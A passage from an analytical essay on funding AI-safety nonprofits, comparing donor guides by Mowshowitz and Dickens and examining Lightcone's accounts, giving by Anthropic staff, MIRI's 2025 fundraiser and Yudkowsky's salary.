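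Mowshowitz sorts groups by how confident he is in them and by how much more money they could use. Even a low-confidence listing is high praise, because he leaves most organisations out. He silently drops any that he considers a poor use of extra money, and removes any that ask to be left out, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a group's absence. He also warns that he did not have time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

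Michael Dickens, who planned to give $40,000 in late 2024, first decided that policy work was more promising than technical research. He then listed every AI-policy group he could find and spent an hour or two on each, stopping as soon as he found a reason not to give. He supported his choice of cause with a model, using inputs he called made up, in which policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, policy work did more than 1,000 times as much good, while research came out ahead if researchers had close to an even chance of making AI safe without government help. The model is mostly useful for identifying which assumptions to dispute.

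Neither man examines budgets as closely as Larks did. Mowshowitz estimates roughly whether a group's funding gap is under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or larger. Dickens mainly wants to know whether there is a gap. He ruled out the Future of Life Institute, whose work he partly admired, because it had a $400 million endowment. He emailed some groups about their finances, and not all answered.

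Neither Dickens nor Mowshowitz sorts groups by staff pay. Dickens broadly agreed with another donor that several existential-risk groups could be much more frugal and get about the same results, but he didn't mark down particular groups for their salaries. Mowshowitz, by contrast, recommends unconditional grants to outstanding individuals, large enough that they needn't worry about reasonable expenses, because he thinks constant fundraising damages their work.

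They differ more over trust. Mowshowitz thinks people who have done exceptional work deserve more latitude on their next project and shouldn't have to prove their value again every year. Dickens looks for groups that say loudly and credibly that preventing an AI catastrophe is their priority. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had found no grantmaker he trusted enough to follow, and that he suspected a large minority of people in AI safety of predictably making things worse. His test is easy to apply, but a group that does useful work quietly with officials will tend to fail it. He had noticed a related problem in 2024. He won't fund a group if he can't tell what it does, but explaining itself takes time away from the group's work.

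He also gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus" in 2025, because it had been among his favourites in both 2015 and 2024. This consistency is decent evidence that he will keep favouring MIRI, but weaker evidence that MIRI is good, since the same outlook produced both judgements.

### What it means when large funders say no

Mowshowitz and Dickens draw opposite conclusions when a large funder hasn't backed a group. Mowshowitz worries about adverse selection. Funders have probably already paid for the obviously good projects, so the obvious ones still short of money are those that other people looked at and didn't fully fund. He is happy to give when he knows why a project lacks money, for instance because nobody else has heard of it. He therefore advises donors to use local knowledge and back people whose work they have seen. Dickens's rule of thumb in 2024 was to avoid groups that Open Philanthropy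 had funded, because he thought the funder had poor judgement about AI policy and preferred groups that behaved respectably and played down the danger of extinction.

Each of them is right about some refusals. A small donor who steps in is making a mistake if the funder turned the group down because its work was weak. But a refusal is weak evidence about the group's quality if the funder disliked its politics or had no programme that covered it.

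An Open Philanthropy employee made a similar case in late 2024, writing in a personal capacity and admitting that several senior colleagues disagreed. The employee thought small gifts could still make a difference in four situations:

- The work would suffer if a large funder paid for most of it, usually because it needs to be independent.
- The funder couldn't find, assess or pay for it in time, as with a sudden event or somebody's change of career.
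- The law limits the size of a gift, as it does for political campaigns.
- The large funders have decided to stay out of that area.

The third situation is the clearest, because a billionaire can't legally fill the gap. Somebody at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, likewise told Dickens that its political action committee depended on small donors even if the group as a whole was well funded. But most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which can't support political groups. Anyone who took Karnofsky's advice in 2012 and put money aside in such a fund has the same problem.

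The second advantage can disappear quickly. For a quick and fairly safe gift, the employee suggested Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. A $1,000 gift in 2024 may have helped Epoch publish a short report sooner, but it can hardly have changed what Epoch did two years later.

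### When insiders recommend their colleagues

The employee thought that people who work in the field make the best small donors, because they hear about projects early and can judge them. One reader was nervous about people giving money within the circles where they work and socialise. The employee agreed that donors should mark a gift down heavily if it creates or worsens such ties, and suggested funding strangers thousands of miles away who work on a neglected line of research. Such a gift still uses the donor's expertise but loses most of the advantage of hearing about projects early, which comes from knowing people.

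Mowshowitz and Dickens both disclose their ties to groups they assess, in enough detail for readers to take them into account. Mowshowitz's guide lists his own nonprofit, Balsa Research, first, under a heading that makes the connection plain. His top choice is Lightcone Infrastructure, and he discloses that he sits on the board of its former parent charity, publishes on its website, and has known everyone involved for a long time. Dickens had friends at METR and at Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He learned that a friend worked at METR only after he had written his assessment of it. He ranked Palisade fourth and told readers that he might have put it third if he hadn't been trying to resist his bias.

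Such a declaration lets a reader discount one judgement and keep the rest, but it doesn't help the reader assess groups that neither man knew well enough to consider.

### Lightcone's open accounts

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. In December 2025 its head, Oliver Habryka, published a fundraising appeal of almost 15,000 words with these accounts for the year:

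| Lightcone in 2025 | US dollars (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1 million of mortgage interest | 3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | 3.2 million |
| Donations needed to cover Lighthaven's loss | 0.4 million |
| Donations spent on LessWrong and other projects | 1.7 million |
| Donations spent on interest deferred from 2024 | 1.0 million |
| Total donations spent | 3.1 million |

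Habryka had told donors a year earlier to expect a shortfall of $2.9 million, including $1 million of deferred interest. The actual shortfall was about 7% larger, which makes the forecast respectable for an organisation that changes its projects as often as Lightcone does. He also said that with $2 million from the next round of giving Lightcone would carry on as before, and that with less than $1.4 million it would probably close and start selling Lighthaven. At the time, it had less than a month's spending in the bank.

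The earlier forecast included $1.4 million for six core staff. One reader calculated that this was about $230,000 each and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Some of the $1.4 million went on payroll costs, and Habryka put the average salary at about $190,000 and the median at about $160,000. The chief technology officer earned about $300,000 and had made more than $400,000 before joining.

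Lightcone aims to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Its staff had previously earned roughly 1.4 times their present pay, had firm offers at that level, or had their market value estimated by outsiders with industry experience. Nobody could produce such evidence in 2011, when donors argued over whether Yudkowsky could have earned a programmer's salary. By late 2025 pay had fallen below 70% because Lightcone hadn't raised it for some time.

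Halving salaries would have saved about $570,000, less than a third of the forecast shortfall, and left staff earning roughly 35% of their market pay. Habryka didn't think it made sense for anyone to give up more than 30%. Some donors see a pay sacrifice as a sign of honesty, and Lightcone's staff do well by that test. One donor wrote that somebody who could clearly earn more elsewhere has less motive to mislead donors about the charity's value, but gave this only about 2% of the weight in a decision.

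Donors can't tell from open accounts what the work is worth, and Habryka's estimates of its value vary widely. He calculated that matching the *AI 2027* website's 10 million page views with paid advertising would have cost about $20 million, but running advertisements on the site would have earned about $20,000. He also compared the hours people spent on the site with the figures for 80,000 Hours, and concluded that the project justified at least $15 million. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million. The *AI 2027* team put Lightcone's share nearer 15%, or $2.25 million, which is about one year of the donations Lightcone needs. Habryka warned readers not to take such figures at face value, and he wasn't certain that the attention had done good.

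He also quoted people who disagreed with him. Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI-safety group that also seeks donations, advised against giving and argued that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. Another reader would gladly have funded Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did more good than independent blogs, and wished the two were separate organisations. A donor who agrees cannot easily fund only one of them, even by earmarking the gift.

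### Why most large funders stay away from Lightcone

Habryka told donors that most large funders can't support Lightcone. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had left this area. FTX had collapsed, and some newer programmes pay for research but not for the websites and buildings that researchers use. Lightcone is a good test of Mowshowitz's rule about refusals, because donors can find out the reason for the refusal. Eli Rose, who used to assess Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures had left before Open Philanthropy reached a decision. He thought donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options.

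Rose also gave reasons for caution. His team had surveyed people doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and many credited LessWrong, but the survey would have missed most people the site had put off the field. He guessed that extra money achieves less at Lightcone than at many other groups, because users write most of what appears on LessWrong. He said he felt no personal debt to the organisation, which makes his support more useful to an outsider than a friend's praise.

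The main exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Lightcone's friendships reduce its funding because about half of the recommenders have typically had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's applications. Tallinn also helped Lightcone pay a $1.7 million settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and he expects to pay only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until the other half adds up to $1.29 million. If a panel with no recusals would have recommended $2 million, a panel with half its members recused might recommend $1 million, and Lightcone would receive $500,000.

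Habryka is also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightcone helped build the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide its money. He wrote that he hadn't felt comfortable applying for grants from a programme that Lightcone ran. Donors should still keep these links in mind when reading his list of supporters, which includes Mowshowitz and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* and paid Lightcone less for its work than the staff time cost. Both supporters may be right about Lightcone, but their approval isn't independent of it.

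### Money from AI-company staff

Habryka expected the next large donors to be employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He thought there was about a 35% chance that it would sell shares to the public in 2026, and that its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of that year. The company did go public, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report from late 2026, put its value at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

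The money will arrive later than Habryka guessed, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company will also match their gifts of shares. Some donors had planned for this giving. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio thought a small donor's dollar would be worth more before the large gifts arrived, so he intended to give early.

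Everyone who might benefit now has a reason to befriend these employees. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, an EA Forum post, warns that dishonest appeals, or every group pitching the employees directly, could weaken the trust that lets grantees speak frankly to funders. Mowshowitz sees the same problem for donors. He thinks Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully say he didn't decide where his gifts went, and could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted money. Some groups have instead approached the professional advisers who help new donors plan their giving, which spares the employees direct pitches but gives the advisers a great deal of influence.

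The conflict is sharpest for nonprofits that judge AI companies. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its safety policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for groups that might review the company's safety claims. METR is an obvious example. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the EA Forum that METR would accept gifts from staff at AI companies if those staff weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by or at the direction of employees of the leading AI companies.

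The stricter rule is costly for METR. Barnes had also written that METR competes with those companies for researchers and that their rising pay made recruiting harder. METR is therefore refusing money from the same boom that raises its wage bill. It still relies on the companies for free use of their models, and discloses this.

Some money from Anthropic staff may reach METR anyway. The phrase "at the direction of" covers an employee who gives through a donor-advised fund, but the rule doesn't mention former employees who still hold shares. METR also takes grants from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, one of the advisers that Transformer expects to handle gifts from Anthropic staff. The fund managers choose the recipients, so no employee directs the grants, which is probably enough to protect METR's judgement of any one company. The money would still depend on how well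 the industry does.

AVERI, a newer nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, made the opposite choice. The Decoder reported that it raised $7.5 million, partly from AI-company employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said such donors "know where the bodies are buried". They may well want stricter audits than their employers do. But many also own shares that could lose value after a damaging audit, and an outsider can't tell which motive is stronger.

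The money could also shape the field without anyone bribing a reviewer. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another EA Forum post, argues that Anthropic's staff share information sources, friends, advisers and a financial interest, so their gifts will converge enough to change which groups can grow. It concedes that the company has thousands of employees with different views, and that people at drug companies often donate to the industry's critics. Both points are plausible, but nobody could test them while most of the shares were still locked up.

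If the gifts do converge, groups that want to stop what the donors' employers are doing will lose out. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, said that PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to receive much of the money. Dickens had given most of his 2024 budget to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Few large funders want to pay for that work, so small donors to PauseAI US have little reason to fear that their gifts merely replace someone else's.

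## MIRI asks small donors again, 2025–2026

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. Until about 2022 it had mainly tried to solve the technical problem of building very capable AI safely. Since then, as MIRI (2025) explained to donors, it had turned to warning people about the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. A separate team was drafting an international agreement to halt the race.

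MIRI had managed without a fundraiser because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021 alone, according to ProPublica. MIRI then spent more than it received every year, and its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve. Its median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, and it wanted two years' spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it asked for $6 million.

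The forecast was uncertain. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for that year, but its tax return later showed $6.5 million, 16% more. MIRI also warned that it could spend more than $10 million in 2026. At $10 million a year, $16 million would last about 19 months.

### What came in

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the results:

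| Source | US dollars |
| --- | --- |
| About 350 donors, December 2025 | 1,802,437 |
| Match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | about 1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor, January 2026 | 2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | 10 million |
| Total | about 16.3 million |

The first two rows cover the fundraiser itself, which reached 57% of its target. The 155 returning donors gave an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors about $3,500. The typical gift was probably much smaller than these averages, because around 50 people gave $5,000 or more.

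About 70% of the small donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on 31 December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million, and MIRI would have lost any part of the grant it couldn't match. Without the last day's gifts, it would have lost about $380,000. Donors' gifts therefore did bring MIRI extra money from the fund. But the fund could presumably have granted that money to another group, so the match made little difference to a donor who liked its other grantees just as much.

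The anonymous donor offered $2.9 million specifically to complete the $6 million goal, when MIRI was about $2.8 million short. If small donors had given another $500,000 in December, this donor might well have given $500,000 less, freeing that money for something else, as funging does. The small donors' response may also have persuaded the large donors to give. MIRI doesn't say why either large donor gave.

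Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune also funds Good Ventures. His $10 million was more than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI and over five times what the 350 donors gave together. As in the 2019 appeal, small donors gave without knowing that a much richer donor was about to cover the shortfall.

MIRI wrote that it had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding the new money to the $10 million it had expected to hold gives about $26 million, or more than three years of spending at the forecast rate. MIRI could use some of it to hire faster. Still, donors in late 2026 have much less reason to think MIRI is short of money than donors had a year earlier.

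### Two kinds of donor

When MIRI posted its appeal on the EA Forum, a reader asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over the previous several years. The reader understood that MIRI kept most of its work private for safety reasons. They thought this might be reasonable when asking a few large donors, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. They suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still running.

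A MIRI employee, giving his own view, replied that MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail, and not because of secrecy. It was therefore asking for money only from people who were happy to fund a range of experiments, most of which might fail, in the hope of an occasional great success. People who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less, he wrote. He said MIRI had posted on the forum mostly for the few readers who liked its approach, and because the communities shared so much history.

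The reader wasn't satisfied. Other organisations that change projects often, such as Rethink Priorities and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, still have to answer questions from donors who care about effectiveness. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and how it had divided the money among the projects.

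The employee then answered some of this in a few lines, which weakens his earlier claim that such answers didn't suit MIRI's way of working. He called MIRI's mathematical research on agents a "slam dunk" at the time, and the book another. He called an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

The failure is the most useful of the three. MIRI spent $14.5 million in total over those two years, so the push cost less than that, but a donor can't tell whether it cost $2 million or $10 million. From the figure, donors could see how much MIRI is willing to risk on one idea. Publishing it in 2025, long after the project had ended, would not have reduced MIRI's flexibility.

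His evidence for the first success was that the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, which measures influence on other researchers. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted in 2016 that the problems were crucial to making AI safe, and Yudkowsky himself said in the early 2020s that technical work wouldn't be finished in time. MIRI could point to the book's sales, millions of views of interviews, and members of Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking. Its appeal sensibly called these promising signs and said it was too early to judge the impact with confidence.

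The employee also said that MIRI's staff seemed well calibrated when they estimated a project's chance of success. If so, about three in ten of the projects they rated at 30% would succeed. Good calibration would be a strong argument for funding high-variance work, and donors could check it if MIRI recorded a forecast and a budget for each project and published them when the project ended. The employee gave no figures, so for now donors have only his impression.

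The reader's comparison with other groups isn't perfect, because funders can say whether a Rethink Priorities report helped them make a decision, whereas MIRI is trying to change what governments do about a technology that doesn't exist yet. But most of the reader's questions were about what MIRI had tried, spent and learned, and an organisation can answer those without measuring its effect.

MIRI lost little by failing to persuade this reader, because donors who didn't need itemised answers soon gave it $12.9 million. The reader's request was still reasonable, since a small donor normally can't phone the chief executive and published records are the only substitute.

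Other critics under the appeal criticized Yudkowsky's record of predictions. One said that Yudkowsky had once expected AI built from hand-written rules to reach human-level intelligence, and had never explained why he changed his mind. Another reader found a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said such systems would not reach that level. The critic later looked up the old conversation and admitted misremembering important details. It is reasonable to judge MIRI by a record of predictions, provided people check it, because its results are so hard to measure.

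### The accounts

In 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute's books weren't ready for an auditor. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) include an auditors' opinion that the 2024 accounts present its position fairly in all material respects, and the same auditors had approved the 2023 accounts. They gave no opinion on whether MIRI's internal controls work well, so the audit offers some reassurance, but not a guarantee, to someone who still worries about the 2009 theft.

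The accounts also show how far MIRI had changed direction. The last column comes from its appeal, which may divide costs a little differently:

| US dollars (millions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Outreach | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Administration and fundraising | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Total | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

Most of the governance team's work counts as research, so the mathematical work that earlier donors paid for is only a small part of the first row. MIRI expected to spend about $5.4 million on people in 2026, or two-thirds of the total, compared with 80% in its 2020 budget. It also set aside $1.2 million, excluding pay, for outreach programmes, an expense that mathematical work doesn't have. The book hasn't covered its own costs.

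ProPublica's page for MIRI puts executive compensation at 48% of spending in 2024, up from 19% the year before, which could easily mislead donors. MIRI had evidently moved several researchers and other staff from "other salaries" to executive compensation in its tax filing. Other salaries fell by $1.6 million that year, almost as much as executive pay rose, and total wages grew by only 4%. MIRI's five paid officers received about $1.45 million including benefits, or 22% of spending. That is still a larger share than the 13.6% that ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists for METR, and one salary accounts for much of the difference.

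### Yudkowsky's salary

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its Form 990 for 2024, lists $599,970 in reported compensation for Yudkowsky and $12,018 in other benefits. The previous return listed $573,477. The table below compares these figures with those from earlier years, using the US consumer price index to adjust for inflation. The 2010 return gives only a total for all officers, so the first row uses the $84,000 that Yudkowsky had described as about right for 2009.

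| Year | Reported compensation | In 2024 dollars (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 84,000 (estimate) | 121,000 |
| 2014 | 103,120 | 137,000 |
| 2018 | 125,000 | 156,000 |
| 2022 | 188,233 | 202,000 |
| 2023 | 573,477 | 590,000 |
| 2024 | 599,970 | 600,000 |

After inflation, his pay rose by about two-thirds between 2010 and 2022, then almost tripled in a single year. By 2024 it was about five times its 2010 level. In 2024 it made up 9% of MIRI's spending and slightly exceeded the $595,907 MIRI received in gifts and grants. The comparison with gifts and grants sounds worse than it is, because MIRI was spending gifts from earlier years.

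Most of the other staff earned far less. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, earned $241,531 in 2024, and Soares earned $236,614. Excluding Yudkowsky, the 27 other people MIRI employed at some point in the year averaged about $137,000 in wages. The return also has a column for benefits and deferred pay, which is easy to miss. It adds $222,834 to the $296,735 reported for the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Counting that column, his total rose from $206,638 in 2023 to $519,569 in 2024.

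MIRI has not publicly explained Yudkowsky's 2023 pay rise. Its tax return for that year is the first on ProPublica's page to list him as chair. Donors know the board's general procedure for setting pay, but not which jobs it compared his with.

MIRI's board may have raised Yudkowsky's pay to match what it had paid an outside specialist. In 2021, MIRI paid the programmer Edward Kmett $599,902, while Yudkowsky, its founder, earned $166,490. Yudkowsky's 2024 pay was almost exactly the same as Kmett's had been. This explanation is a guess, and MIRI could settle the question by giving its reasons.

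On the EA Forum in early 2026, a commenter suggested that a donor had asked for Yudkowsky's high salary so that he would be rich enough to say AI wasn't dangerous if he came to believe that. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that didn't pass through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him savings after years of low pay, so that he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. The commenter accepted that the gift was separate from the salary, which remains unexplained.

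In a recruitment notice for its communications team, MIRI (2025) said that its salaries vary and that it tries to meet each employee's needs. It expected to pay most people between $80,000 and $160,000, and "stellar" candidates much more. It invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. MIRI's usual range is unremarkable, since FAR.AI advertised for a *Senior Communications Manager* at $125,000 to $175,000.

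The notice mixes two ways of setting pay, by what people need and by what they are worth. Yudkowsky defended his own salary in 2011 on the basis of need, but it would be hard to justify $600,000 that way. Paying people what they are worth could justify that figure, but then donors would want to know how MIRI calculated it.

### What AI companies pay

Tax returns used to be a good source on pay at OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reported that OpenAI paid a top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016. The returns have since become much less useful. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's nonprofit filing for 2023 listed $322,201 for its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The figure left out any shares in the company, which could be worth far more.

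Forum users offered more recent figures. One put pay for senior technical staff at OpenAI at about $900,000 a year in cash and shares. Another said that a job on the company's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from its models, started at $310,000 to $460,000 plus probably another $500,000 in shares, and that METR paid up to $450,000 for a senior researcher. These informal estimates are far above ordinary nonprofit pay.

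By that standard, $600,000 is about two-thirds of what a senior engineer at OpenAI might earn, close to the 70% that Lightcone aims for. But Yudkowsky isn't a machine-learning engineer, and nobody has shown that an AI company would hire him as one. He is now mostly a writer and public speaker. One defender thought his market value in that role was well above his salary, but admitted this was harder to demonstrate. A bestselling author can earn a great deal, but most authors don't, and MIRI expects to receive little or nothing from the book.

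The case is easier to make for Soares, who worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI. He could probably go back and earn more than $236,614.

### Critics and defenders

The argument about Yudkowsky's pay began in a discussion of an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works to speed up AI. One reader suggested that the founders' financial interests had shaped their opinions. Another replied that MIRI had the same problem, because if Yudkowsky and Soares announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably dry up and both would lose their jobs. The second reader was arguing that people should stop making such accusations, not accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of dishonesty.

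Yudkowsky's history is strong evidence against the charge. He held much the same views when he earned about $84,000. He also said he had twice changed MIRI's mission sharply, first in 2001, when he told its main financial supporter that making AI safe might be a problem in itself. A defender added that the founders of a successful AI start-up could become billionaires, so they faced a much greater temptation.

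But a high salary could still make it harder for him to change his mind, because he would lose it if MIRI closed. Savings reduce that pressure because he would keep them. If donors want him to be free to say he was wrong, the gift of cryptocurrency was a better way to do that than a raise.

Some critics thought Yudkowsky should have refused the money or given it away. One said that anyone so worried about AI would keep perhaps $235,000 and spend the rest on reducing the risk. V_V had made a similar argument about a far smaller salary in 2011. Another critic was more concerned that opponents could quote the figure to discredit Yudkowsky with people who might otherwise support AI safety, which they couldn't easily do with a salary under $250,000.

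This is the most serious objection now that MIRI depends on public persuasion. A mathematician's pay has little effect on whether readers accept a proof, but someone who warns the public about a disaster needs to seem disinterested. Nobody has measured how many people the salary puts off, and it may be few. But the salary had already become an argument against him on a forum where many readers share his concerns.

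Defenders sometimes strengthened the critics' case. One tried to show that $235,000 wasn't much money in the AI industry by saying that MIRI had once paid him at close to that rate when he was a "basically unproductive" intern. A donor might reasonably take this as evidence that MIRI had overpaid interns.

### Whether high pay makes these gifts poor value

Another forum member objected more broadly that AI-safety researchers earn very high salaries, especially at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the payoff from their work seemed small, so a small donor would do better to fund proven health programmes. Donors don't pay the salaries at AI companies, but those companies recruit from the same pool of people as nonprofits, so their pay raises nonprofits' costs.

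The usual reply is that spending can't be judged without knowing what it achieves. Suppose a bed-net charity saves a life for $5,000. With $8 million, MIRI's forecast budget for 2026, the charity could save 1,600 people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, MIRI would do as much good if a year's work cut the chance of everyone's death by one in 5 million. If MIRI halved its spending on staff and still did the same work, its budget would fall to $5.3 million, and it would need to cut that chance by only one in 7.5 million.

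So even an enormous pay cut wouldn't change the comparison much. Whether MIRI is a better choice than bed nets depends on whether a year of its work reduces the risk by one in a thousand, one in a billion, or not at all. The work could also increase the risk, for instance by turning AI safety into a partisan issue.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that MIRI is good value. One in 5 million sounds easy to achieve, and donors can't check it. A researcher at Rethink Priorities once estimated the value of a colleague's work at anywhere from the mid six figures to the high seven figures. That range spans more than a factor of ten, even though the researcher worked inside the organisation and advised funders who can report back.

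Pay matters more when a donor has already decided to fund AI safety and is choosing between similar groups, or when an organisation has to choose between one expensive person and several cheaper ones. If Yudkowsky had earned about the same as Bourgon in 2024, MIRI would have saved roughly $360,000, enough for two more people at the top of its ordinary pay range, with some left for benefits and payroll taxes. The relevant question is whether Yudkowsky would have stayed for less, not whether the two hires would achieve more than he does, because MIRI might have been able to hire them and keep him. He had stayed for more than twenty years at much lower pay.

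In December 2025, MIRI wrote that it was unsure whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. At that point, paying the salary left less money for new hires. After the gifts of early 2026, it could afford both.
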